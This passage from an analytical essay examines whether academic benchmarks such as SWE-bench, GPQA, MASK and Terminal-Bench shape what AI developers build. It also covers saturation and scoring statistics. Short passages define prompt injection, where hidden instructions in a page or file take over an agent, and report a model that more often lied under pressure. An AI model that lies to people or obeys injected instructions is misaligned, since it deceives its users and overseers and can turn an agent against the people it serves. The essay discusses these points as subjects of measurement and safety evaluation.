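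Some of its criticisms do apply to those tests. Bean and colleagues point out that AIME problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, because students solve them without calculators. A model could therefore do well on AIME and still make mistakes with larger numbers. AIME 2025 was the benchmark that developers reported most often that year, and a company that selected its models by that score would not have seen this weakness.

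## Whether benchmarks change what developers work on

The fourth premise of the leverage argument is that a benchmark changes a developer's priorities. Training toward a test doesn't show this, because a developer that already planned to improve its models' programming may use a programming test only to measure progress.

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) argues that benchmarks determine what types of AI systems people build. Laboratories at the top of a leaderboard win prestige, citations and public trust, so others design systems that can compete. This explains why developers would respond to a benchmark, but it doesn't show how differently they would have behaved without one.

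Developers' goals can also influence benchmarks. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 12*, part of a course on training language models, benchmarks reflect the training goals of their era, even though people also use benchmark scores to make training decisions. For example, OpenAI's interest in mathematics helped bring about FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. Branford and Kraft mention that OpenAI paid for its creation and then used it to advertise the o3 model.

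### What would count as evidence

The available evidence is indirect, because nobody can observe what OpenAI would have built in 2024 without SWE-bench. The simplest evidence is timing. If a developer starts working on an ability soon after academics publish a test of it, the test may be the reason, but it probably isn't if the developer was already selling a product that needed the ability. Timing can mislead, though, because academics and developers often notice at about the same time that models are ready for a new kind of task.

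A better method is to compare the tested skill with a similar skill that no popular benchmark covers:

effect = (*T*₂ − *T*₁) − (*U*₂ − *U*₁)

Here *T* is the models' score on the tested skill and *U* is their score on the untested one, before (1) and after (2) developers adopt the benchmark. Suppose both scores start at 20%, and the tested one rises to 60% while the untested one rises to 45%. General progress then accounts for 25 of the 40 points gained on the tested skill, and the benchmark accounts for the other 15. This estimate is too low if practice on the tested skill also improved the untested one. It is too high if developers adopted the benchmark because customers already wanted that skill, or if the models had memorized some of the answers.

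Staff can also say why they started a project. This is the only direct evidence about motives, but people who helped build a benchmark have an incentive to believe it mattered.

The most convincing evidence that benchmarks influence developers would be if academics published a test of an ability that no customer pays for and developers then began to improve it. Commercial demand could not explain that change. Honesty and social bias are closer to this case than programming, which is about as far from it as possible.

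### How OpenAI remade SWE-bench

OpenAI adopted SWE-bench for its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking catastrophic risks. The framework treated the ability to do software work without supervision as a key component of "medium" risk from autonomous models. Staff found that agents sometimes failed SWE-bench tasks because the tasks were badly designed. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how they repaired the benchmark.

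One faulty task came from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. A user had reported that a function ignored its "copy" setting. The test required the function to display an exact warning that the setting was unused and would be removed. The project's programmers had agreed on that wording in a discussion that the model wasn't shown. A model that made the setting work, as the user seemed to want, would fail the test.

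OpenAI recruited 93 Python developers and made them pass an entrance test based on 50 tasks that its own engineers had labeled. The developers reviewed 1,699 of the 2,294 tasks, with three people independently reviewing each one. They rated how vague the issue was and how unfair the tests were, both from 0 to 3. OpenAI dropped a task if any of its three reviewers gave a 2 or 3 or reported another serious fault. At least one reviewer thought the issue was too vague in 38.3% of tasks, and at least one thought the tests might reject correct solutions in 61.1%. OpenAI dropped 68.3% of the tasks, which left about 540, and chose 500 of those. It kept as many as possible of the tasks that would take a person more than an hour and picked the rest at random.

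OpenAI made this rule strict, accepting the loss of some sound tasks to be more confident in the rest. If each of the three reviewers wrongly objected to 10% of the sound tasks, together they would remove 27% of them.

With the best available scaffold, GPT-4o scored 16% on SWE-bench and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Part of the increase came from easier tasks. Reviewers estimated that about 22% of the original tasks would take an experienced programmer at least an hour, compared with 9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so removing impossible tasks contributed to the increase.

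Carlos Jimenez and John Yang, who led the original benchmark, are two of the new version's 16 authors. They and OpenAI wrote new testing software that runs each task in its own container, a sealed copy of the required setup. A university group could have designed the review but would have struggled to pay for it. If each of the 5,097 reviews took half an hour, the developers spent more than 2,500 hours on them.

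### Evidence that SWE-bench changed priorities

Shunyu Yao, another SWE-bench co-author, said in Latent Space's *Language Agents*, an interview from around the release of OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, that a year earlier "literally nobody was working on coding." This was an exaggeration, as Yao half admitted, since GitHub Copilot already had many users. Yao complained more specifically that researchers had models write a short program in one pass, without running it, reading the error messages or revising it. Yao found this baffling because programming seemed the best use for agents. It is valuable work, and a computer can check the result.

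SWE-bench required models to work on a whole codebase, which is hard to do in one pass. Within a year of its release, academics and startups had built many agents for it. By early August 2024 the best agent solved 20% of the tasks, compared with 1.96% for Claude 2 at release. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller and easier version, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold (the software around the model) and 28.3% with a later one, so outsiders had raised its score tenfold without changing the model. This is good evidence that the benchmark changed what some people worked on, but most of them did not work for frontier developers.

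Frontier developers soon adopted the benchmark too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that SWE-bench Verified became a standard metric in announcements of frontier models. The 2025 data from Baack and colleagues support this, with the benchmark ranking fifth in popularity among Western developers and fifth among Chinese ones. Most of the popular benchmarks ranked much higher in one group than in the other.

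In *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, a February 2026 interview by Latent Space, Olivia Watkins, a researcher on OpenAI's evaluation team, called SWE-bench Verified one of the field's "North Star" coding benchmarks. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said that benchmarks become popular when they measure something important and models get perhaps 20% right, because people then have something to improve their models on. She added that OpenAI and the rest of the industry had learned a lot from SWE-bench Verified.

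Glaese's responsibilities included Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so this testimony suggests that people who could direct work on a product treated the score as a goal. But Glaese also helped create SWE-bench Verified, and neither employee said that OpenAI would have neglected coding without the benchmark.

### Why coding agents were likely anyway

Companies could see the opportunity in automating programming without a benchmark. Coding tools such as Copilot had paying customers before SWE-bench existed, and Cognition built Devin as a product to sell. Companies also had millions of old software projects to practice on, with tests already written.

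*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a supply chain of companies that build environments where models practice office work, such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. AI developers pay for these environments because they want to sell the resulting abilities. Academics have also written tests of web browsing, but scores on those tests would rise whether developers were responding to the tests or to their customers.

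OpenAI also remade SWE-bench before relying on it, keeping the academics' basic design but deciding which tasks to include. In February 2026, after another audit, it stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, from the company Scale AI. Latent Space commented that only OpenAI could have made that decision with such authority. A developer that can repair, promote and retire a test does not depend much on the people who wrote it. Still, OpenAI put a lot of effort into repairing an academic test in 2024 when it could have written a new one, which suggests that SWE-bench's popularity had already limited the company's choices.

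SWE-bench's place in the Preparedness Framework is weaker evidence of influence than it first appears. Under the framework's beta version, OpenAI could deploy any model rated "medium" or lower after safety measures. SWE-bench was one of several tests that helped determine whether a model had reached medium, so a high score could change a model's risk rating but would not stop its release.

Coding ability also kept improving after scores on SWE-bench Verified leveled off, so developers were evidently working on programming for reasons other than this score. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI dropped the benchmark. The Latent Space host said that during that time users noticed clear differences between successive versions of GPT-5 that hardly showed up in the benchmarks. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes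 the test as focused on simple bug fixes in familiar projects, which leaves out a great deal of programming. Glaese mentioned, for example, tasks that last hours or days, good judgment about design, and code that a team can maintain.

A proper comparison of the skills benchmarks test and the skills they don't might show whether benchmarks change what developers work on. METR's study of software maintainers comes closest to this, but it found only weak evidence that the automated scores were diverging from the maintainers' judgments.

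SWE-bench probably affected when and how developers worked on coding agents, but not whether they did. Without it, they would probably still have been selling such agents by 2025. They might have started some months later, and they would have judged the agents by different tests, perhaps programming contests or private tests. This is a lot of influence for seven academics with a small budget, but it is less than the fourth premise suggests if "priorities" means the choice of what to build.

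### Choosing problems

Yao made a broader case for benchmarks in *The Second Half* (2025), written after he joined OpenAI, arguing that AI research is moving from solving problems to defining them. In the first half, researchers won recognition for new methods. The paper on AlexNet, the Toronto network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, has more than three times as many citations as ImageNet itself. The paper on the transformer, the design behind current language models, has over 160,000 citations, while the report on the translation contest where that design first performed well has about 1,300.

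Yao thinks a general recipe has since made most specialized methods unnecessary. A developer trains a large model on a huge amount of text, lets it reason before it acts, and then rewards it for succeeding at a task. The hard part is deciding which tasks are worth rewarding, which Yao says takes skills similar to a product manager's. This sounds promising for universities, since choosing a problem takes far less computing power than training a frontier model.

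However, the essay also contains a serious objection to the leverage argument. Yao writes that a new method designed for one task might improve the score by 5%, while the next general model improves it by 30% without explicitly targeting the task. If so, scores can rise quickly on a benchmark that no developer cares about. A rising score is therefore almost no evidence that the benchmark changed anyone's priorities, and researchers have to look at what developers did.

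Another limit is that a test published too early may have no effect on developers, however well it is designed. Yao's history of OpenAI gives an example. Years before ChatGPT, the company created Gym, a standard set of games and other tasks for training AI. It then tried to turn websites and computer programs into similar tasks with World of Bits and Universe. OpenAI had the tasks, the scores and the money to pursue them, but never came close to a system that could use a computer. According to Yao, models first had to acquire general knowledge from text.

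If general training raises most scores anyway, a new test is most likely to change developers' priorities when it measures an ability that this training doesn't provide. Yao points out that benchmarks normally treat every task as independent, so an agent starts afresh each time, whereas a human programmer gets better at fixing one company's software after months of working on it. Yao says academia lacks good benchmarks for such long-term learning, and so has no way to justify the memory methods that agents would need.

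Benchmark authors can also influence developers by joining them. When Latent Space asked whether Yao's move to OpenAI was connected with SWE-bench Verified, Yao called it a coincidence, but a good one. People also move from developers to universities. Karthik Narasimhan, Yao's doctoral adviser and coauthor on SWE-bench, helped write the paper on the first GPT model while visiting OpenAI, then became a professor at Princeton.

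A benchmark author who joins a company can help decide what it trains next, with far more computing power than a university could provide. This may well be a stronger influence than the benchmark itself, but it is no longer academic influence in the sense of the leverage argument, because the company employs the author and can keep the next test private. Authors also have reasons to leave universities. Yao estimated in the interview that papers on methods get a hundred times as many citations as papers on tasks, although more students were starting to see benchmarks as a way to have an impact.

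### When developers ignore a test's purpose

A test that developers take seriously may still not influence them as intended. GPQA was written for research on scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. This research required questions that experts could answer but other people could not, even with a search engine.

In an experiment of this kind, a non-expert might answer a GPQA question with help from a model that is sometimes wrong. For example, two copies of the model could argue for different answers, and the person would choose between them. The researchers know the correct answer, so they can score the supervision method by how often the person gets it right.

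Developers instead give the same questions to the model alone and report how many it answers correctly as a measure of scientific knowledge or reasoning. GPQA Diamond, a subset of the questions, was the most popular benchmark for closed models in 2025. The reported score does not measure how well non-experts can catch a model's mistakes, which GPQA was meant to help improve. A model could answer 96% of the questions correctly while a non-expert working with it still accepted every one of its mistakes.

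A high GPQA score shows that a model can answer questions whose answers most people can't check. A score for the model alone doesn't show whether people could supervise it with better methods, which is the question GPQA was meant to help study. Baack and colleagues therefore read too much into a high score when they take it to imply that a model has outgrown human oversight, an implication they think feeds stories about superhuman AI.

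LiveCodeBench has had a milder version of this problem. The LiveCodeBench paper describes the benchmark as a test of coding ability, but Baack and colleagues found that only 53.7% of the releases that reported it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning. Alibaba used several labels, including "post-training" and "text," and xAI changed its label from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence."

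These labels can mislead customers about what a model is good at, but they don't change the questions. A developer that wants a higher LiveCodeBench score still has to make its model solve more programming problems. LiveCodeBench's creators have lost some control over how people interpret the score, but little of their influence over training. GPQA's creators lost more, because developers used the questions to measure something else.

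### Safety and bias tests

The leverage argument is hardest to make for safety because commercial demand for safety is often weak. None of the 231 benchmarks that Baack and colleagues found in the 2025 announcements addressed safety or bias. For instance, they looked for but did not find tests of how models portray race and gender, or tests of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to take control of an agent.

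The study may have missed some of these results because it left out system cards, which contain many safety tests, though not always academic ones. The next table compares the sections in Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with those in its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The last two rows show two well-known capability tests for comparison.

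| Benchmark | What it tests | Builder | Own section in June | Own section in September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Reliance on social stereotypes | New York University | Yes | Yes |
| StrongREJECT | Resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards | Berkeley, with others | No | No |
| AgentHarm | Refusal of harmful agentic tasks | Gray Swan AI and UK AISI, with others | No | No |
| MASK | Lying under pressure | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Yes | Yes |
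| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | New York University | Yes | No |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | Princeton and Chicago, then OpenAI | Yes | No |

Only BBQ and StrongREJECT are academic benchmarks in the strict sense, and only BBQ has its own section. BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, dates from 2021. A typical item describes two people of different ages or backgrounds and includes a question about which of them did something discreditable. The description doesn't contain enough information to tell, so the correct answer is that it can't be determined. Other versions of the item supply the answer, so a model can't get a good score by always declining to choose.

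Anthropic gave BBQ a section in another 2026 card. The test has lasted longer in these documents than the far more famous SWE-bench Verified. But a developer can report a test for years without competing on it. BBQ takes up about three pages of a September card that runs to more than 200, and Anthropic's summary of results doesn't name it.

Anthropic does compete on some safety tests. According to the June summary, Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark, and in the September summary Mythos 5.1 is described as Anthropic's most robust model so far on an outside test of the same problem. These passages resemble the ones about coding records. Prompt injection also matters to customers, who will hesitate to let an agent read their email if any message could take it over.

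Honesty under pressure, which MASK measures, has less obvious commercial value. According to the September summary, Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to lie if it judged that the lie would do little harm. Anthropic disclosed this and released the model anyway. We can't conclude from one release that MASK has no influence on training, since Anthropic may correct the problem in a later model. But a developer would be less likely to release a new flagship that was worse at programming than its predecessor.

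Safety results can change what a developer works on. In June, Anthropic found in testing that Mythos 5 had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It changed the instructions the model receives on the company's website, and said it was also working on the problem in training for future models. Anthropic thus said directly that test results affected its training. However, Anthropic describes the tests as part of its own standard safety evaluations, so the example is better evidence that tests influence developers than that academics do. Anthropic also had strong legal and reputational reasons to act.

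An academic safety test can become a standard without appearing in announcements. Branford and Kraft cite RealToxicityPrompts, which checks whether a model continues text with insults or hate speech. It became an accepted measure of toxicity and part of larger test suites, despite known biases. But it relies on Perspective, an automated scoring service that is run by a Google subsidiary and is due to close. Researchers have limited control over their benchmark if a company can shut down the service that scores it.

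Regulation might give developers a reason to care about benchmarks that their customers ignore. Branford and Kraft point to the European Union's AI Act, which sets requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk systems. A benchmark score would matter to developers if regulators accepted it as evidence that a system meets those requirements.

### Safety scores that rise with general ability

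A developer can also improve a safety score without giving safety any priority. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined scores on standard capability tests into a single measure of general ability and compared it with models' scores on safety benchmarks. Many safety scores closely tracked general ability. Scores on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, were among them, probably because a model that knows more facts makes fewer factual mistakes.

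If scores on a safety test closely follow general ability, a developer could build a larger model, get a better score and present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. Bias tests generally followed ability much less closely, so a good result on them was harder to get as a side effect of making a model more capable.

The models studied date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact correlations are out of date, but the method is still useful for finding out whether a safety benchmark changed a developer's priorities. Researchers should ask how much more a model's safety score improved than its general ability would predict. Suppose a new model scores 10 points higher on a safety test, and past models with the same gain in ability improved by 9. Special effort on safety could then explain at most one point of the improvement.

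Ren was also the lead author of MASK, which followed in 2025. It uses neutral questions to establish what a model believes, then pressures the model to say something else. Honesty here means that a model's statements match its beliefs, even if those beliefs are mistaken. Mythos 5.1 was more capable than Mythos 5 on most of Anthropic's capability tests but less honest under pressure, which fits the idea that capability and honesty can be measured separately.

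### When measuring an ability speeds it up

If benchmarks influence developers, a test of a dangerous ability might help create that ability. OpenAI used SWE-bench to monitor models for risky autonomy, while the rest of the industry, and parts of OpenAI, treated a higher score as a goal. GPQA was designed to help people supervise powerful models, but it became a target for developers trying to make models more powerful.

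The scaffolds for GPT-4 are the clearest sign that a public benchmark can speed up development. Without SWE-bench Lite, fewer people would have worked on getting that model to fix software. OpenAI instead concluded from the same result that a risk assessment has to allow for improvements outsiders may make after a model's release. On that view, the benchmark helped reveal what GPT-4 could already do with better tools, which is useful to learn early if somebody would have built those tools anyway.

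A benchmark's harm and its influence both depend on what developers would have built without it, and when. If demand from paying customers would have produced coding agents at nearly the same time, SWE-bench deserves little blame for speeding them up and little credit for changing the industry's direction. Advocates who claim that benchmarks have a large influence on useful abilities and none on dangerous ones need to explain the difference.

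Such a difference may exist, but it could strengthen the worry. There was already a market for programming before SWE-bench. An ability mainly useful for causing harm has fewer legitimate buyers, so a public leaderboard would add relatively more to the incentive to improve it.

A test of a dangerous ability can be worthwhile even if it speeds up the ability's development, provided it gives enough warning. For example, a test might bring the ability forward by two months but reveal it six months before it becomes a serious threat. People could then start preparing eight months before the threat would otherwise have arrived. If nobody acted on the warning, the test would only make the threat arrive two months sooner.

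Authors can reduce the risk by leaving out some of the features that make a benchmark popular, such as public questions and a leaderboard. A test meant as a warning needs to reach the people who decide on safeguards, and it can do that without these features. But an academic group gives up a lot by keeping a test private, since the test brings fewer citations and developers have no public score to defend. Tests of honesty or resistance to prompt injection create less conflict between popularity and safety. Their authors can encourage as much competition as they like, provided that developers can't win simply by building a more capable model.

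## Saturation: when scores near the top stop telling models apart

Saturation can end a benchmark's influence within months, contrary to the leverage argument's last premise that this influence lasts. A benchmark is saturated once the gap between the best score and the achievable maximum is smaller than the smallest difference between two models that the test can reliably detect.

### Why the maximum can be below 100%

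If the answer key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer loses the point. Since an estimated 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors, a model with perfect knowledge would be guaranteed only about 93.5%. If it matched the key on a quarter of the faulty questions, it would score 95.1%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that such errors could make scores level off below 100%.

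Finding a benchmark's exact maximum achievable score requires checking every item, and inferring it from a plateau can be misleading. Scores on SWE-bench Verified seemed to have reached a ceiling at 80.9% when OpenAI dropped the benchmark in February 2026. By June, R&D World listed Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5%. Either many of the remaining tasks were solvable, or newer models had memorized some of the solutions.

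Whether an agentic benchmark is saturated also depends on the scaffold. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. According to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the model got that score with OpenAI's own scaffold and 62.7% with a neutral one.

### What 500 items can and cannot show

A model that scores 50% on a 500-item test has 50 points left to gain, and its score has a standard error of 2.2 points. At 95%, it has 5 points left to gain and a standard error of 1.0 point. The room for improvement has shrunk by 90%, but the standard error has shrunk by only about half.

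On SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% and Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0%, a difference of about five tasks. If we treat the two results as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.939 × 0.061/500 + 0.950 × 0.050/500) ≈ 0.014,

or 1.4 points. The 1.1-point lead is therefore about three quarters of a standard error. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 45% of the time. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, and even they differ by half a point on this test, although Fable 5's safety classifiers may account for some of that.

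With a standard error of 1.4 points, the test can reliably detect differences of about 2.8 points. A model at 95% could still improve by five points if every task were sound. If 11 of the 500 tasks were impossible, it could improve by only 2.8 points, and the benchmark would be saturated by the definition above.

Treating the results as independent wastes information, because both models attempted the same tasks. A paired comparison uses only the tasks that one model solved and the other failed. If one model alone solved *b* tasks and the other alone solved *c*, the difference between their scores is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*. The table applies these formulas to a lead of five tasks, or one point.

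| Tasks only the leader solved | Tasks only the other model solved | Standard error | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.4 points | 2.2 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.8 points | 1.3 |
| 28 | 23 | 1.4 points | 0.7 |

The last row is close to what we would see if the two models' failures were independent. Models usually fail on the same tasks, so the truth is probably nearer the first two rows. Pairing makes the comparison more precise, but not enough to make a lead this small convincing. Even in the first row, two equally good models would split five tasks 5–0, in one direction or the other, about 6% of the time. A paired comparison also requires each model's result on every task, which a headline percentage doesn't provide.

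Grading errors make the problem worse. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found that the score gaps between neighboring agents in the top ten on SWE-bench Verified are smaller than the error from the benchmark's tests.

A benchmark can also stop separating models when their scores are well below the maximum. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports scores for three sizes of GPT-5.4 on the benchmark's 731 public tasks. With a plain command-line scaffold, the largest model scored 50.5%, and the two smaller ones scored 38.3% and 37.4%. With OpenAI's Codex scaffold, the largest scored 54.7%, and the smaller ones scored 50.7% and 52.1%, respectively. The better scaffold helped the smaller models most, so the gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank from 13 points to four.

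### How long benchmarks last

The table gives the age of five well-known benchmarks when models reached the scores shown.

| Benchmark | Released | High score | Age at that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2020 | Over 90%, January 2025 | Over 4 years |
| GPQA Diamond | Late 2023 | 96.0%, September 2026 | Almost 3 years |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 95.5%, June 2026 | 22 months |
| SWE-bench Pro | Autumn 2025 | 80.3%, June 2026 | About 8 months |
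| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 74.2% with tools, November 2026 | 22 months |

Some of these benchmarks stopped being useful before the date in the table. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, thinks GPQA became saturated around the end of 2025, about two years after its release. OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified after 18 months.

SWE-bench Pro was meant to be a harder replacement, but the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If OpenAI is right that about 30% of its tasks are broken, that score is already above the roughly 70% that the sound tasks alone would allow. Humanity's Last Exam is less saturated. In June 2026 the best score without tools was 59.0%. With tools, Mythos 5 scored 64.5%, about the same as Mythos Preview's 64.7%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had gained almost ten points.

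Academic publishing is slow by comparison. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) first appeared as a preprint in January 2025, when models already scored above 90% on MMLU. *Nature* published it a year later, on January 29, 2026, as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. SWE-bench Pro went from hard to nearly saturated in less time than that. Conference papers also fall behind. *Terminal-Bench* (2026), an ICLR paper on a test of command-line work, reports that frontier models score below 65%, but by June 2026 Mythos 5 had scored 88.0% on a slightly revised version of the test.

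Preprints prevent most of the practical harm from slow publication, since developers can use a test as soon as it is online. The delay still matters to the researchers who made the test. A doctoral student may need a published paper to get a job, and by the time it appears, reviewers and employers may regard the benchmark as obsolete.

### Why a finished test loses its influence

A developer whose model already scores 95% can gain at most five more points, and customers are unlikely to notice them. The same effort could add 30 points on a newer test. Competitors have no reason to work on the old test either, because they can at best tie. The Center for AI Safety describes developers moving from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro as scores approached the ceiling.

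The first lab to saturate a benchmark does get some publicity. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath Tier 4 near the top of its announcement and presented saturation as an achievement. Labs may therefore make a final push on a benchmark that is nearly saturated.

Old tests also remain in combined rankings. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* page still listed GPQA Diamond among the nine tests in its main index. But a saturated test adds nearly the same amount to every leading model's total, so developers have little to gain by competing on it.

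To stay influential, a benchmark needs a harder version before developers lose interest. GLUE had one such successor, SuperGLUE, and Terminal-Bench had three in little more than a year.

### Terminal-Bench, from version 1.0 to 4.0

Terminal-Bench tests how well agents do complex work through a computer's command line, such as configuring a server or repairing a program. Its team released the first version on May 19, 2025, and announced four days later that Anthropic had included the benchmark in the model card for Claude 4. By late June the startup Warp led the leaderboard with a score of 52%.

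Version 2.0, with 89 tasks, followed in November 2025. Four months later, in March 2026, the team called for contributions to version 3.0. It wanted 100 tasks, of which the best models would solve at most 30% at release. Version 3.0 ended up with 74 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.4% of them. Models had improved while contributors were still writing the tasks.

By then, scores on version 2.1, a revision of 2.0, had bunched together. The Terminal-Bench 3.0 announcement compares six models on versions 2.1 and 3.0.

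| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.3% | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% |

On the harder version, the range of scores more than doubled, from 9 points to 19.5, and Grok 4.5 fell from second place to fourth. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 grew from 4.9 points to 12.7. But with only 74 tasks, the standard error of that difference could be as high as 7 points if the results were independent, so even the larger lead is not conclusive by itself.

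Terminal-Bench 4.0 was ready by September. The team now treats the benchmark as software that it updates continually. It calls a task saturated when every model in the latest generation, including the small ones, solves it in five out of five attempts. It removed two tasks under this rule and six more because models refused them, their solutions were public, or they had other faults. It also repaired 19. Testers must now rerun their models when the first digit of the version number changes. A change to the second digit requires only regrading, and a change to the third leaves old results valid.

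Pruning tasks this way costs less than writing a new benchmark, but running the pruned benchmark is expensive. Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion tokens for its entry on the version 4.0 leaderboard, and Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion. By comparison, the whole Holistic Agent Leaderboard used 2.5 billion tokens and cost Princeton's team about $40,000.

Companies whose models the benchmark ranks provide much of its support. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, the cloud company Modal and six other firms sponsored version 3.0. Those six include Scale AI, Turing and Handshake AI, which sell training data to AI developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai, SpaceX's AI division and the nonprofit Laude Institute provided grants for the version 4.0 experiments. The data companies also supplied tasks. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, says most of the tasks it supplied were scientific workflows and that it can provide more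 experts in difficult fields than other suppliers. Park (2026), writing for Turing, calls Turing "one of the top data partners."

Having several rival sponsors makes it harder for any one developer to tilt the results, but the sponsors still share an interest in tests of work they plan to sell. A data company has a further interest because it can sell developers practice material for the same kinds of task. The people who run Terminal-Bench have kept it influential through four versions, but they no longer run it on a university budget.

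Terminal-Bench-Science, a Stanford-led offshoot, promises on its website that scientists, "not model developers or data vendors," will set the standard. Its first version, from August 2026, had 70 tasks, and the best model solved 30.0%. OpenAI reported 64.6% in September and Anthropic 74.6% in November. If developers worked on scientific tasks because of the benchmark, it influenced them a great deal, but it may have little useful life left after about three months.

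### Joining many tests on one scale

Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, accept that individual tests will saturate and combine them instead. Their statistical model gives each AI model *m* an ability *C<sub>m</sub>* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D<sub>b</sub>* and a slope *α<sub>b</sub>*. The predicted score is

score(*m*, *b*) = *σ*(*α<sub>b</sub>*(*C<sub>m</sub>* − *D<sub>b</sub>*)),

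where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>) is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. With a slope of 1, one more unit of ability raises the score from 50% to 73%. A model that is already three units above the difficulty gains only three points from the same improvement, from 95% to 98%. This is saturation expressed as a curve.

Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models' scores connect the tests they took. For example, a 2023 model with scores on MMLU and GPQA and a newer model with scores on GPQA and FrontierMath would together connect MMLU to FrontierMath. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They found that the best models had improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

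The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues say is not true. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Results also vary by subject on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method with newer data. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but on software alone Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. A different choice of tests can also reverse the overall result. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts GPT-6 Astra five points behind Fable 5.1 on its own index.

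A model's high place on such a scale is also weak evidence of how well it can do a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

The common scale is useful for studying progress over many years, but it needs a steady supply of hard tests. If a new model got the maximum score on every benchmark in the collection, any sufficiently high ability estimate would fit the data about equally well. The scale also does little to increase academics' influence on developers, because a developer has less reason to try to score well on one test among dozens, and some influence shifts from the people who write the tests to those who choose them.

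### Grading more than pass or fail

Hu argues that much apparent saturation comes from the scoring rather than the tasks. Most agentic benchmarks grade a long attempt as simply pass or fail. ALE-Bench uses programming contests in which better solutions earn more points. Its top ten models have different contest scores, but all tie when graded only on whether they beat the median human. In a rerun of Terminal-Bench, models with the same pass rate differed more than tenfold on a quantity the tests don't measure.

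Hu proposes giving credit for how far a solution exceeds a dated reference point, and reporting cost separately. This lets developers extend a benchmark's life with little work, because they can keep its tasks. It only works when a task produces a quantity worth improving, such as a program's speed. Multiple-choice questions produce no such quantity, and making a correct bug fix run faster may not be useful.

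### Unsolved problems as test items

Authors can also build a test from problems that no human has solved. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) lists four features of the classic benchmarks: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading and experts who outperform the models. It recommends giving up at least one. Epoch's FrontierMath: Open Problems gives up the last, using mathematics problems that people have tried and failed to solve but for which a computer program can check a proposed solution.

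Such a test has no answer key to copy, and a correct solution is valuable in itself. Academics are well placed to write such tests, since they know which problems in their fields are open and worth solving. Burnham says that the hard part is finding interesting problems whose solutions a program can verify, and that AI systems are not yet good at suggesting such problems.

Each unsolved problem can test discovery only once, because after one model solves it and the solution becomes public, other models can look it up. Unsolved problems also vary so much in difficulty that the percentage a model solves means little, and Epoch suggests treating each one as a case study. Progress on them can be fast. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model answered six or seven of the ten research-level questions in the second "First Proof" set. OpenAI says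 GPT-6 Astra had helped solve long-standing open problems by its release in September.

### Requiring consistent answers to easy questions

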